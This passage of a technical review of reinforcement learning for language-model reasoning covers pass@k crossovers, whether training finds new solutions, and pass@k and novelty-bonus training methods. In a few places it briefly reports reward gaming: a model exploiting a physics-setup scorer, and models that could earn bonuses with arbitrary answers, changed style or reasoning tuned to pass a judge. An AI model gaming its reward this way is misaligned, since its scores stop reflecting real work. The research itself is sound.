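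Zhou and Li grouped the equations by their first number and the operation that follows it. They then measured how much less probability the later model assigned to known correct solutions. The average drop in log-probability per token was 4.50 before the first operation and 0.28 after it. In the GRPO run, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71.

Giving the model an opening, such as "4 ×", tests whether it can still finish solutions it has stopped trying. Supplying openings that the late PPO model seldom chose raised its rate of correct completions from 1.8% to 21.2%. At step 50, the model completed only 11.3% when given an opening, so training had made it better at finishing solutions but less likely to start them. Sina's *门锁在入口，房间里都开着* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, describes 28 openings that appeared early in training but in none of the late model's 320 samples. Given those openings,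 the late model completed 52.9% of the solutions.

This matches the example with methods A and B. A correct opening that the model rarely samples receives few updates and loses probability to more common openings that work equally well. Countdown is a short game with a clear first move, so the result may not fully apply to longer reasoning. On six mathematics benchmarks, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models also lost variety in their first calculation, but on longer problems, carrying out the rest of the solution was a second obstacle.

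Where the loss occurs suggests where to intervene. Prompting the late PPO model to use another method did little, but blending the weights of its later layers with those from step 50 raised the share of correct equations it found by 37% without lowering pass@1. Zhou and Li also examined OLMo 3, an open model that went through supervised training, then preference training, then RLVR. Its pass@1 rose over these stages while its first calculations stayed varied.

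## Whether training finds solutions the base model could not

This narrowing would matter less if training also made new problems solvable, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Some hold that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, increasing the frequency of solutions it could already write. Others hold that training can find solutions the base model lacks. Since a base model could in principle produce any text, the dispute is about solutions so unlikely that no practical number of samples would contain one.

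### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for the sharpening view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from each of several base models and from versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 tries.

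Several other tests supported this finding. The base model also solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. During one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 helped only slightly. Lost entropy was only part of the cause. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k, which Yue and colleagues attribute to reasoning patterns it learned from its teacher.

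They also measured how predictable the trained model's answers are to the base model. The measure is perplexity, which for an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had perplexities under the base model in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains these reasoning paths. But perplexity averages over all tokens, and a few tokens can decide an answer. In a 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.20, lowering the probability of a single token to one in a million raises the perplexity only to 1.22, even though the base model would then almost never generate that token.

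### What pass@k leaves open

A pass@k curve is an average over problems, so losses on some problems can hide gains on others. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 95 problems and no chance of solving another five. After training, it has a 60% chance on 90 of the 95 and on two of the five, and no chance on the remaining eight. Pass@1 rises from about 5% to 55%, but pass@256 falls from 95% to 92%, even though the trained model can solve two problems that the base model could not.

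*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (2026) reports a similar mixture in real models. On 3,000 new problems, four models trained from one base model with GRPO fell behind it at about 200 tries per problem and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout. Across the study's model pairs, reinforcement learning improved performance on hard problems on average. The loss at large $k$ came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

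Failing $k$ times does not prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries on average has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row.

A correct answer does not prove that the reasoning was correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes by hand. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems at least once but less than 5% of the time, and it produced a sound solution to 24 of them. On AIME 2024, it did so for five of six such problems, excluding one ambiguous case. These checks suggest that luck is not the main explanation, but the AIME sample is very small.

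### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that lucky answers matter much more. Their measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts a try as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning before the answer) are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked doubtful cases by hand.

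They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. Under CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training cutoff, so the model could not have memorised their solutions. The difference was small on easier mathematics sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

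A reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Let these two chances be $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and let $p$ be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. The average reward is $p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{sound}} = (1-p)(\alpha - \beta), \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = -p(\alpha - \beta)$$

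With $p = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.05$, these are +0.765 and −0.085. The signal disappears once every rollout gives the right answer. After Wen and colleagues reran DAPO's recipe for 400 steps, the model answered most training problems correctly almost every time, but on a typical problem about 30% of the correct answers still came from flawed reasoning.

The CoT-Pass@k results weaken the evidence from crossing curves in mathematics, but they don't show that training finds solutions the base model could not. The argument about advantages assumes that some rollouts already contain sound reasoning, so it describes sharpening toward sound reasoning instead of toward correct answers. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that training may have taught the model to write reasoning that passes this particular judge's checks.

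Lucky guesses are largely not a problem in programming, because a program has to pass tests. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B outperformed the distilled model it was trained from, at up to 1,024 tries, on most versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Skywork-OR1, trained from the same distilled model, also outperformed it on the version they tested. Yue and colleagues had found crossing curves in programming with other models, so crossing is common but depends on the training recipe.

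### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

The best-known evidence that training can find solutions the base model could not comes from ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training that Liu, Diao and colleagues published in 2025. They suspected that earlier runs had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. The first version trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps, and the second extended this to 3,000, using problems from mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and instruction following. The recipe keeps a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model, so the policy can keep moving away from its starting point.

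According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new reasoning patterns after training but acknowledged some loss of pass@k. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, say the wider coverage was found on synthetic reasoning tasks. A base model has seen little text about such tasks and often fails them, which leaves much more room for improvement than on standard mathematics problems.

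Synthetic tasks also let researchers test whether a model can combine skills in new ways. In Countdown, every solution is a tree of operations, and each branch is a smaller problem. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training, using tree shapes they had not seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first, such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$, and still had trouble with expressions that nest operations on the right, such as $a-(b\times(c+d))$.

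Reusing known operations in an unseen arrangement is a meaningful kind of novelty, since much of mathematics consists of it. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because a base model that knows the operations might also find the arrangement with enough samples. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on several tasks of this kind. Reinforcement learning mainly improved accuracy on the first try, and the two methods performed similarly at larger $k$.

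### Problems unsolved in 1,024 tries

Base models solve nearly all the problems in ordinary benchmarks within 1,024 tries, so these benchmarks can rarely show whether training finds new solutions. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a benchmark from problems that models failed to solve. They started with 53,682 competition problems and removed those with answers that are hard to check automatically. Of the rest, they kept problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had failed 16 times, took a random sample, and used stronger models to confirm the listed answers. They then drew 1,024 answers per problem from each of 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

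The benchmark has 181 problems that at least one model never solved, including 41 that none of the eleven base models solved. They are not especially hard for people, with a median difficulty of 4 out of 10. To test a training method, researchers take the problems that its base model failed and count how many the trained model solves in 1,024 tries.

| Trained model | Training method | Problems the base model failed | Solved after training |
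|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| ProRL, first version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, second version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

An extra 1,000 training steps let ProRL solve only two more problems. Skywork-OR1 did better, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that its higher temperature and entropy control let it explore more. It also started from a larger model, which could also explain its lead. The distilled models show that training can make many of these problems solvable, although those models started from different base models.

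Even the modest gains from reinforcement learning may be partly luck. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, but the problem is included in the test because the model happened to fail 1,024 times. If training changes nothing, the trained model still has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in another 1,024 tries. Sampling the base model again would show how many of the apparent discoveries are due to chance.

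### Finishing, reliability and reach

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) controls for this kind of luck. It compares 20 released models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) to the models they were trained from, all of which already wrote long chains of thought. Each model answered each physics or mathematics problem eight times, under several limits on answer length.

Yang divides every change in accuracy into three parts. Finishing means giving an answer before the tokens run out. Reliability means being right once finished. Reach means solving problems that the starting model could not. Apart from reach, accuracy is the share of answers that finish, $f$, times the share of finished answers that are right, $c$. The change between the base model and the trained one then splits into

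$$\Delta(fc) = \underbrace{(f_{\text{RL}} - f_{\text{base}})\,c_{\text{RL}}}_{\text{finishing}} + \underbrace{f_{\text{base}}\,(c_{\text{RL}} - c_{\text{base}})}_{\text{reliability}}$$

If a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, its accuracy is 30%. If the trained model finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, its accuracy is 49.5%. Of the 19.5-point gain, 16.5 points come from finishing more answers and 3 from getting a larger share of the finished answers right.

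For reach, let $U$ be the problems on which the base model finished all eight answers and got all eight wrong, and let $U'$ be those on which the trained model did the same. With $n$ problems in total and success rates $p_{\text{RL}}$ and $p_{\text{base}}$,

$$\text{reach} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{q \in U} p_{\text{RL}}(q) - \sum_{q \in U'} p_{\text{base}}(q)\right)$$

The subtraction corrects for chance. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, so each model will seem to solve some problems that the other can't.

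When the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit more often accounted for 82% of the change. The base models mostly had the knowledge they needed but ran out of tokens. On problems where the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, the trained models averaged 68% and the base models 44%. On these problems, the base models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens.

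Under the limit used in training, the base model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers in 16 of the 20 pairs. In all 16, training made the finished answers more reliable by an average of 3.2 points, though part of this gain came only from answers better matching the form the checker accepts. Reach averaged 0.3 points over all 20 pairs on the main physics set and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

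Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The first 121 came from four base models.

| Outcome of the check | Cases |
|---|---|
| Base model solved the problem in 56 more samples | 87 |
| Difference disappeared when both models answered again | 22 |
| Answers differed only in form | 9 |
| Trained model had solved new physics | 3 |

Yang read another 23 cases without sampling again and found two more real successes, bringing the total to five out of 144. Two of the five are from the second version of ProRL.

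Reach excludes the trained model's success on a problem if the base model never solves it but runs out of tokens on any of its eight tries. Such problems account for about a tenth of the gain where the base model usually finishes and a third where it often does not. With 64,000 tokens, the base models still solved fewer than half of those that the trained models got right. Counting them as unsolved would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL's second version but leave it below 2 points for every other model in that check. The low figure for reach is therefore fairly robust, with ProRL's second version as the main exception.

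In a separate experiment, Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics for up to 60 updates. Plain reinforcement learning raised its score on held-out problems from 16% to 26%, entirely by helping it finish its answers. Yang then tried five ways to teach the model to set up the physics of problems it almost never solved: a hint in the prompt, a teacher's full derivation, training on written setups, fine-tuning on questions about the setup, and a reward for a good setup. None of the first four did measurably better than plain reinforcement learning on held-out problems. When rewarded for a good setup, the model learned to exploit the scorer.

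Training repeatedly on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28% but did not help on other problems. The model improved on a problem only after it had sampled a success on it, as the base model barrier would suggest. The experiment was small, with one run for most methods, and ProRL's second version trained for 50 times as many steps, so these results can't rule out that knowledge transfers at a larger scale.

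### What changes inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for new abilities in the network's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into features that people can often interpret. They fitted one autoencoder to the base model and all its training checkpoints together, so that each feature would mean the same thing in all of them.

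In a short GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, only about ten features changed much. Those that grew stronger mostly marked formatting, such as breaks between steps and the edges of formulas. Adding these features to the base model's activations raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. This score counted only answers in the right tags, which the base model often left out. When the researchers ignored formatting, the short run made much less difference, but another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the reasoning.

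Du and colleagues also took 29 GSM8K problems that a second model got right after training but had got wrong before it when always choosing the most likely token. They sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29. Because the base model already solved these problems 23.5% of the time with ordinary sampling, the result is good evidence of sharpening on easy problems but little evidence about hard ones.

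The base model strongly shapes the outcome of training on harder problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) evaluated 18 post-training runs on two 1.5-billion-parameter models, using problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of samples. If each run found its own solutions by luck, different runs should improve on different problems.

Independent runs on the same base model mostly improved the same problems. Duan repeatedly split each model's runs into two groups and compared their average gains problem by problem. From how closely the groups agreed, Duan estimated that the highest correlation any predictor could reach with the average gain was about 0.9 for both base models. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 between two groups of four runs. Gains on the two base models correlated at only 0.25, so which problems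 improve depends on the base model as well as the problem.

The base model's success rate only weakly predicted which problems would improve, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29. Something else about the base model makes some rare solutions easy to strengthen, but Duan could not identify it. Individual runs also differed a great deal, and the pattern they shared accounted for about a third of the variation in a single run's gains. The study left out problems that the base model never solved, so it describes which rare successes become common but does not test whether training finds new solutions.

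### Staying close to the base model

Nguyen and colleagues propose an explanation that could reconcile the two sides. They argue that RLVR suffers from primacy bias, a tendency to keep relying on what a network learned first. A network with parameters $\theta$ that stays close enough to its starting point $\theta_0$ behaves almost like a linear function of the change in its parameters:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f(x)\big|_{\theta_0}\,(\theta - \theta_0)$$

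Training in this range mostly reweights features the network already computes. That is enough for problems that suit those features, but other problems require the network to learn new ones.

The linear approximation worked well for four models trained by reinforcement learning, with a KL divergence between the real model and its linear version of 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained on worked solutions, the divergence was 12.7 and 17.9. These figures show that reinforcement learning changed the models less, but they don't establish that the smaller change made hard problems difficult to learn.

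An experiment with a small network that recognises handwritten digits gives more direct evidence. The researchers pre-trained it on data in which some digits were much rarer than others, then applied GRPO with a reward for correct labels. Coverage shrank when GRPO started from the pre-trained network but not when it started from random parameters. Training mainly on the rare digits widened coverage at first, then reduced it as the network forgot the common ones.

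They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems of different difficulty. When they mixed easy and hard problems, the model improved most on the easy ones, a pattern known as the Matthew effect. The table gives pass@128 after 512 steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
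| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the loss, but its gains over the starting model were small. A longer run of up to 2,048 steps on hard problems lowered pass@128 over the whole test set. But on test problems the starting model had never solved, pass@128 rose steadily, and by far more than after training on all problems. Chance rediscovery would affect both kinds of training, so it can't explain the difference.

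This matches the example with 100 problems, in which forgetting old solutions hides the discovery of new ones. The starting model already solves most mathematics problems within 128 tries, so training can add few new solutions but could cause many to be forgotten. The model has little to forget on unfamiliar puzzles, which would explain why ProRL widened coverage there.

But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because training has also found few new solutions to hard mathematics problems. MATH-Beyond counts only problems that the base model failed, so forgetting does not affect its scores. Both versions of ProRL solved fewer than 10% of these problems.

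### Evidence from frontier models

These experiments all used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The leading companies train much stronger models and publish little about how. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, open since 1946. Paul Erdős had conjectured that among $n$ points in the plane, at most $n^{1+o(1)}$ pairs can be exactly one unit apart. The model disproved this by using algebraic number theory to construct sets with $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is about $10^{-38}$. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

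Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model could not have copied the solution from its training text. The result shows that an AI system can discover important new mathematics, but it doesn't show how much of that ability comes from reinforcement learning.

Pre-training on more and better text, or a large search when the model is used, could also have enabled the model to find the solution. To separate these causes, researchers would need to give the base model the same problem and computing power. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

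## Rewarding variety and novelty

Nearly all the training runs compared so far scored each answer on its own, so eight copies of one correct solution earned as much reward as eight different correct solutions. Developers can change what earns the reward while still sampling one token at a time, or they can change which model writes the rollouts.

### Training for pass@k

The most direct change is to train for pass@k itself. For a problem with success rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its gradient is

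$$\nabla_\theta\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

Pass@k training multiplies each problem's ordinary pass@1 gradient, $\nabla_\theta\, p$, by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. With $k = 8$, this weight is about 7.5 at $p = 0.01$, 3.8 at $p = 0.1$, and 0.06 at $p = 0.5$. Problems that the model solves more than about a quarter of the time get less weight than in ordinary training. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also shifts weight toward hard problems, but much less strongly. It gives a problem at $p = 0.01$ about five times the weight of one at $p = 0.5$, compared with about 120 times in pass@8 training.

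In a real run nobody knows $p$, so the weight has to come from the rollouts. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, draw $n$ rollouts, count the correct ones, $c$, and average over every possible set of $k$ rollouts. Each rollout then gets the reward

$$r_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k}{n} & \text{if correct} \\[2ex] \dfrac{k}{n}\left[1-\dbinom{n-1-c}{k-1}\Big/\dbinom{n-1}{k-1}\right] & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

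The bracket is the chance that $k-1$ rollouts drawn at random from the others include a success, so a wrong answer gets credit for the sets in which another answer solves the problem. With eight rollouts, one of them correct, and $k = 4$, the correct one gets a reward of 0.5 and each wrong one gets 0.21. With four correct, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.49, so the update hardly distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. Walder and Karkhanis prove that this gradient estimate is correct on average.

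In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) first split the rollouts into separate groups of $k$, scored each group by its best member, and gave every member the group's advantage. This takes many rollouts, so they next drew overlapping groups at random from a smaller number. With 32 rollouts, this method achieved about the same pass@k as separate groups did with 128. Finally, they calculated the exact average over all possible groups, which removed the noise from drawing groups at random.

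*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) compares these estimators. In their experiments, Walder and Karkhanis used a version that credits a right answer only for sets in which every other answer is wrong. Wrong answers get zero, so no advantage is negative. The gradient is still correct on average, but it is noisier than necessary. Takashiro and colleagues propose the advantage $u_i - v_i$, where $u_i$ is the average best score over all sets of $k$ rollouts that contain rollout $i$, and $v_i$ is the average over all sets that leave it out. These advantages sum to zero in every group. The table gives them for a group of eight, leaving out a constant factor of $k$.

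| Correct rollouts | $k=1$: correct, wrong | $k=4$: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00, −0.14 | +1.00, −0.14 |
| 2 | +0.86, −0.29 | +0.43, −0.14 |
| 4 | +0.57, −0.57 | +0.03, −0.03 |
| 6 | +0.29, −0.86 | 0, 0 |

The exact formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues gives updates in the same direction but divides them by a standard deviation, which restores some weight to easier problems. In experiments with $k = 2$, centring the advantages improved pass@256 over the method of Walder and Karkhanis by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. Estimated gradient noise for the Llama model was 77.4% lower by the end of training.

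### Why pass@k training still needs a success

When all the rollouts fail, the best score in every set is 0. Every reward in the formula of Walder and Karkhanis is then zero, and so are $u_i$ and $v_i$. A weight of up to $k$ can't help, because the gradient it multiplies also depends on successes:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid y \text{ correct}\right]$$

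The size of the update therefore depends on $kp(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is largest at $p = 1/k$ and falls towards zero for harder problems. With $k = 8$, it is 0.39 at $p = 0.125$ but only 0.008 at $p = 0.001$.

Pass@k training can still help indirectly with unsolved problems. It puts little pressure on the model to become more certain about problems it already solves, so its outputs stay more varied and it may find other solutions later. Walder and Karkhanis found a large effect on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles. With ordinary training, Gemma 2 9B solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once during the run. With $k = 8$, it solved 84%, and its success rate per try on held-out puzzles was 26.7% instead of 2.0%. With an entropy bonus, it solved only 25% of the training puzzles.

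On competition mathematics, where ordinary training works, setting $k = 8$ raised Gemma's pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% but lowered its pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. Starting with $k = 8$ and switching to $k = 1$ after 1,500 steps kept most of the pass@16 gain without lowering pass@1.

Chen, Qin and colleagues also tried pass@k training followed by ordinary training on a set of logic and number puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 30.8% per try, compared with 12.9% after ordinary training alone. Much of the difference came from cryptography puzzles, where accuracy was 96.9% rather than 1.2%. The 32-billion-parameter model gained less overall, from 45.2% to 46.8%, because it could learn these puzzles with ordinary training alone.

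Pass@k training takes about as much compute per step as GRPO. Larger values of $k$ shrink the advantages and slow learning, but Chen, Qin and colleagues compensated with a higher learning rate.

The main weakness of pass@k training is that its objective doesn't compare answers with each other, so all correct answers to a problem get the same advantage, whether they use a rare method or the usual one. *Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes it as mostly a way to reweight questions by difficulty. The paper's own method estimates how each token's update affects the probability of the group's correct answers, then gives more weight to updates that lower that probability. This leaves more probability for other answers and raises pass@k.

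Pass@k training can also reward guessing, since lucky guesses count towards pass@k. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that it made wrong answers more varied when the model was unsure, which could mean a wider search or more scattered guesses. They also showed that not every reward for wrong answers helps, because the model got worse when they gave a random 10% to 50% of wrong answers the same reward as a right one.

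### Bonuses for rare final answers

A novelty bonus needs a measure of how unfamiliar a rollout is. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) uses only the final answer. There are far too many possible texts to keep a count for each, but a mathematics problem usually has few different final answers among its rollouts, so the method can count those and apply the optimism that works for multi-armed bandits.

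In its standard form, such a bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the answer has appeared. Suppose all eight rollouts for a new problem are wrong, with seven ending in 12 and one in 40. The verifiable reward is 0 for all of them, but each 12 gets a bonus of 0.38 and the 40 gets a bonus of 1. After subtracting the average, the rollout that ended in 40 has an advantage of +0.54 and the others have −0.08. Unlike pass@k training, this bonus changes the policy even when every rollout fails. The update discourages repeating the same mistake, though it doesn't bring the model closer to a known solution.

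Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes such a bonus hard to control. In this group, the 40 would get an advantage of +2.65 however small the bonus's weight, because the division cancels the weight. When a group has no correct answers, a bonus that is tiny compared with the reward for a correct answer can therefore determine the whole update.

Song and colleagues distinguish two purposes for rewarding variety. Counting answers over the whole training run helps the model find new ones, and this version improved pass@k at every $k$ they tested. Comparing only the rollouts in the current batch discourages repetition and gives a better balance between accuracy and variety when the model is used.

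Counting takes almost no computing power, but the method works only on problems with a manageable set of possible answers, which excludes proofs and most programs. The researchers tested it only on single-turn tasks. It also treats two different derivations of the same number as identical, and a model could earn the bonus without any new reasoning by ending with an arbitrary number.

### Bonuses for prediction error

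A bonus can also reward novelty in the whole text, without needing a list of possible answers. Random network distillation, a technique from video-game research, trains a small network on the model's rollouts to predict the outputs of a second network, whose random weights never change. The small network becomes accurate on familiar kinds of text and stays inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its prediction error measures how unfamiliar a text is.

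Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, apply this to the hidden states of a language model, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. For a rollout $\tau$, they average the hidden states over all tokens at three depths in the network. With $h_\ell$ for the average at layer $\ell$, $f^\star_\ell$ for the fixed random network, $f_\ell$ for the predictor and $d$ for the number of outputs, the bonus is

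$$r_{\text{novelty}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert f^\star_\ell(h_\ell(\tau)) - f_\ell(h_\ell(\tau))\right\rVert$$

The extra networks are tiny compared with the language model. The difficulty is that nonsense is also unfamiliar. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave the bonus to all rollouts, training became unstable, because the model could raise its reward by writing strange text. They therefore restrict it to correct answers:

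$$r(\tau) = r_{\text{correct}}(\tau) + \lambda\, r_{\text{novelty}}(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[\tau \text{ correct}]$$

Here $r_{\text{correct}}$ is +1 or −1 and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. Every correct answer now scores higher than any wrong one, but a group with no correct answers again gives no signal about what to try next. A novelty bonus for all answers can provide a signal on unsolved problems, but it also rewards nonsense. Restricting the bonus to correct answers is safer but limits its effect to problems the model already sometimes solves.

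### Novelty measured in hidden states

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, also use hidden states but need no extra network. They average the last layer's hidden states over all tokens in an answer and compress the result to 512 numbers, which gives a vector $h$. The novelty of a new answer, given the vectors $h_j$ of earlier ones, is

$$\operatorname{div}(h) = h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

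The matrix $\Sigma$ records which directions earlier answers have covered. For example, if the vectors have two numbers, $\lambda = 1$, and nine earlier answers all had the vector $(1, 0)$, then another answer with that vector has a novelty of 0.1, one with $(0, 1)$ has a novelty of 1, and one with $(0.6, 0.8)$ has a novelty of 0.68. The measure works like a count, but it also reflects partial differences between answers.

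The researchers first tested the measure without training. They sampled a large pool of answers, picked one at random, then repeatedly added the answer that was most novel compared with those already chosen. They checked only the chosen answers. With Qwen2.5-14B, this roughly halved the number of checks needed to find a correct answer on four of five sets of problems. The gains were largest on the hardest questions.

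This selection reduces the number of answers to check, but the model still has to generate the whole pool. It follows the same logic as SpannerSampling, whose theory inspired it, and is useful mainly when checking is resource-intensive. Tuyls and colleagues also tried using novelty to steer each token as the model writes, without a pool. On hard MATH problems, this method solved fewer problems than ordinary sampling when few answers were sampled, but more beyond roughly 500 to 640 answers. It needed at least one extra pass through the network per token.

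For training, they added the novelty score to GRPO's reward and computed $\Sigma$ from the other rollouts in the same group. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way solved as many AIME 2024 problems in 80 tries as the version trained with GRPO alone did in 256. It matched the GRPO model's pass@256 with 5.6 times fewer tries on MATH and 13.4 times fewer on GSM8K. It did slightly worse than the GRPO model with few tries, but it avoided the usual fall below the base model at large $k$.

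A rival method that gives more reward to correct answers to which the policy assigns low probability performed nearly as well as the novelty bonus. It was slightly better on AIME 2024 for up to about 64 tries, and the novelty bonus was better beyond that. So part of the benefit may come from favouring unusual answers in general, with the use of hidden states helping further when the number of tries is large.

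Hidden states are an imperfect measure of new ideas. When Tuyls and colleagues sampled the pool at a temperature of 1.5, selecting for novelty did worse than choosing at random, probably because incoherent answers look novel. The method also did not help weak models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose hidden states may carry less useful information. Like the automatic measures that Lee and colleagues tested, hidden states may count new wording as a new approach, so a model might earn some of the bonus by changing its style.

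Tuyls and colleagues also show that the base model assigns lower probability to answers from the model trained with the bonus than to answers from GRPO, and they take this as a sign of new behaviour. Unusual wording would also lower the probability, so the gain in pass@k is stronger evidence. The bonus also doesn't account for earlier batches, so it rewards differences within a group even if the model has produced the same variations many times before.

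### A separate model for exploring

A novelty bonus changes the model that people will eventually use, and it may cause damage that the main reward doesn't measure. If the model loses knowledge of history, for example, a reward for correct mathematics would not reveal or correct this. Punjwani and Goldblum therefore use two copies of the base model, an explorer and a student, and train only the explorer with the prediction-error bonus. The student learns from the explorer's best answers by supervised fine-tuning and then trains with ordinary reinforcement learning.

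A filter between the two keeps only correct answers that finish within the length limit and aren't repetitive. It then takes the shortest remaining answer to each problem, up to 500 in total. The researchers can also train several explorers at once, or repeat the whole procedure with the student as the new starting point. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. All the runs used 300 reinforcement learning updates except the longer DAPO run, which used 1,200.

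| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@64 | Ministral 3 3B, pass@1 | Ministral 3 3B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.4% | 73.8% | 28.0% | 56.5% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% | 29.6% | 60.1% |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3% | 76.2% | 30.9% | 62.4% |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% | 29.2% | 59.2% |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% | 32.2% | 64.6% |
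| Explorers and student, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% | 34.8% | 72.6% |

Adding the bonus directly to DAPO made the answers more varied but slightly less accurate. It also left scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following modestly below the base model's. The separate student avoided this loss and improved at both small and large $k$.

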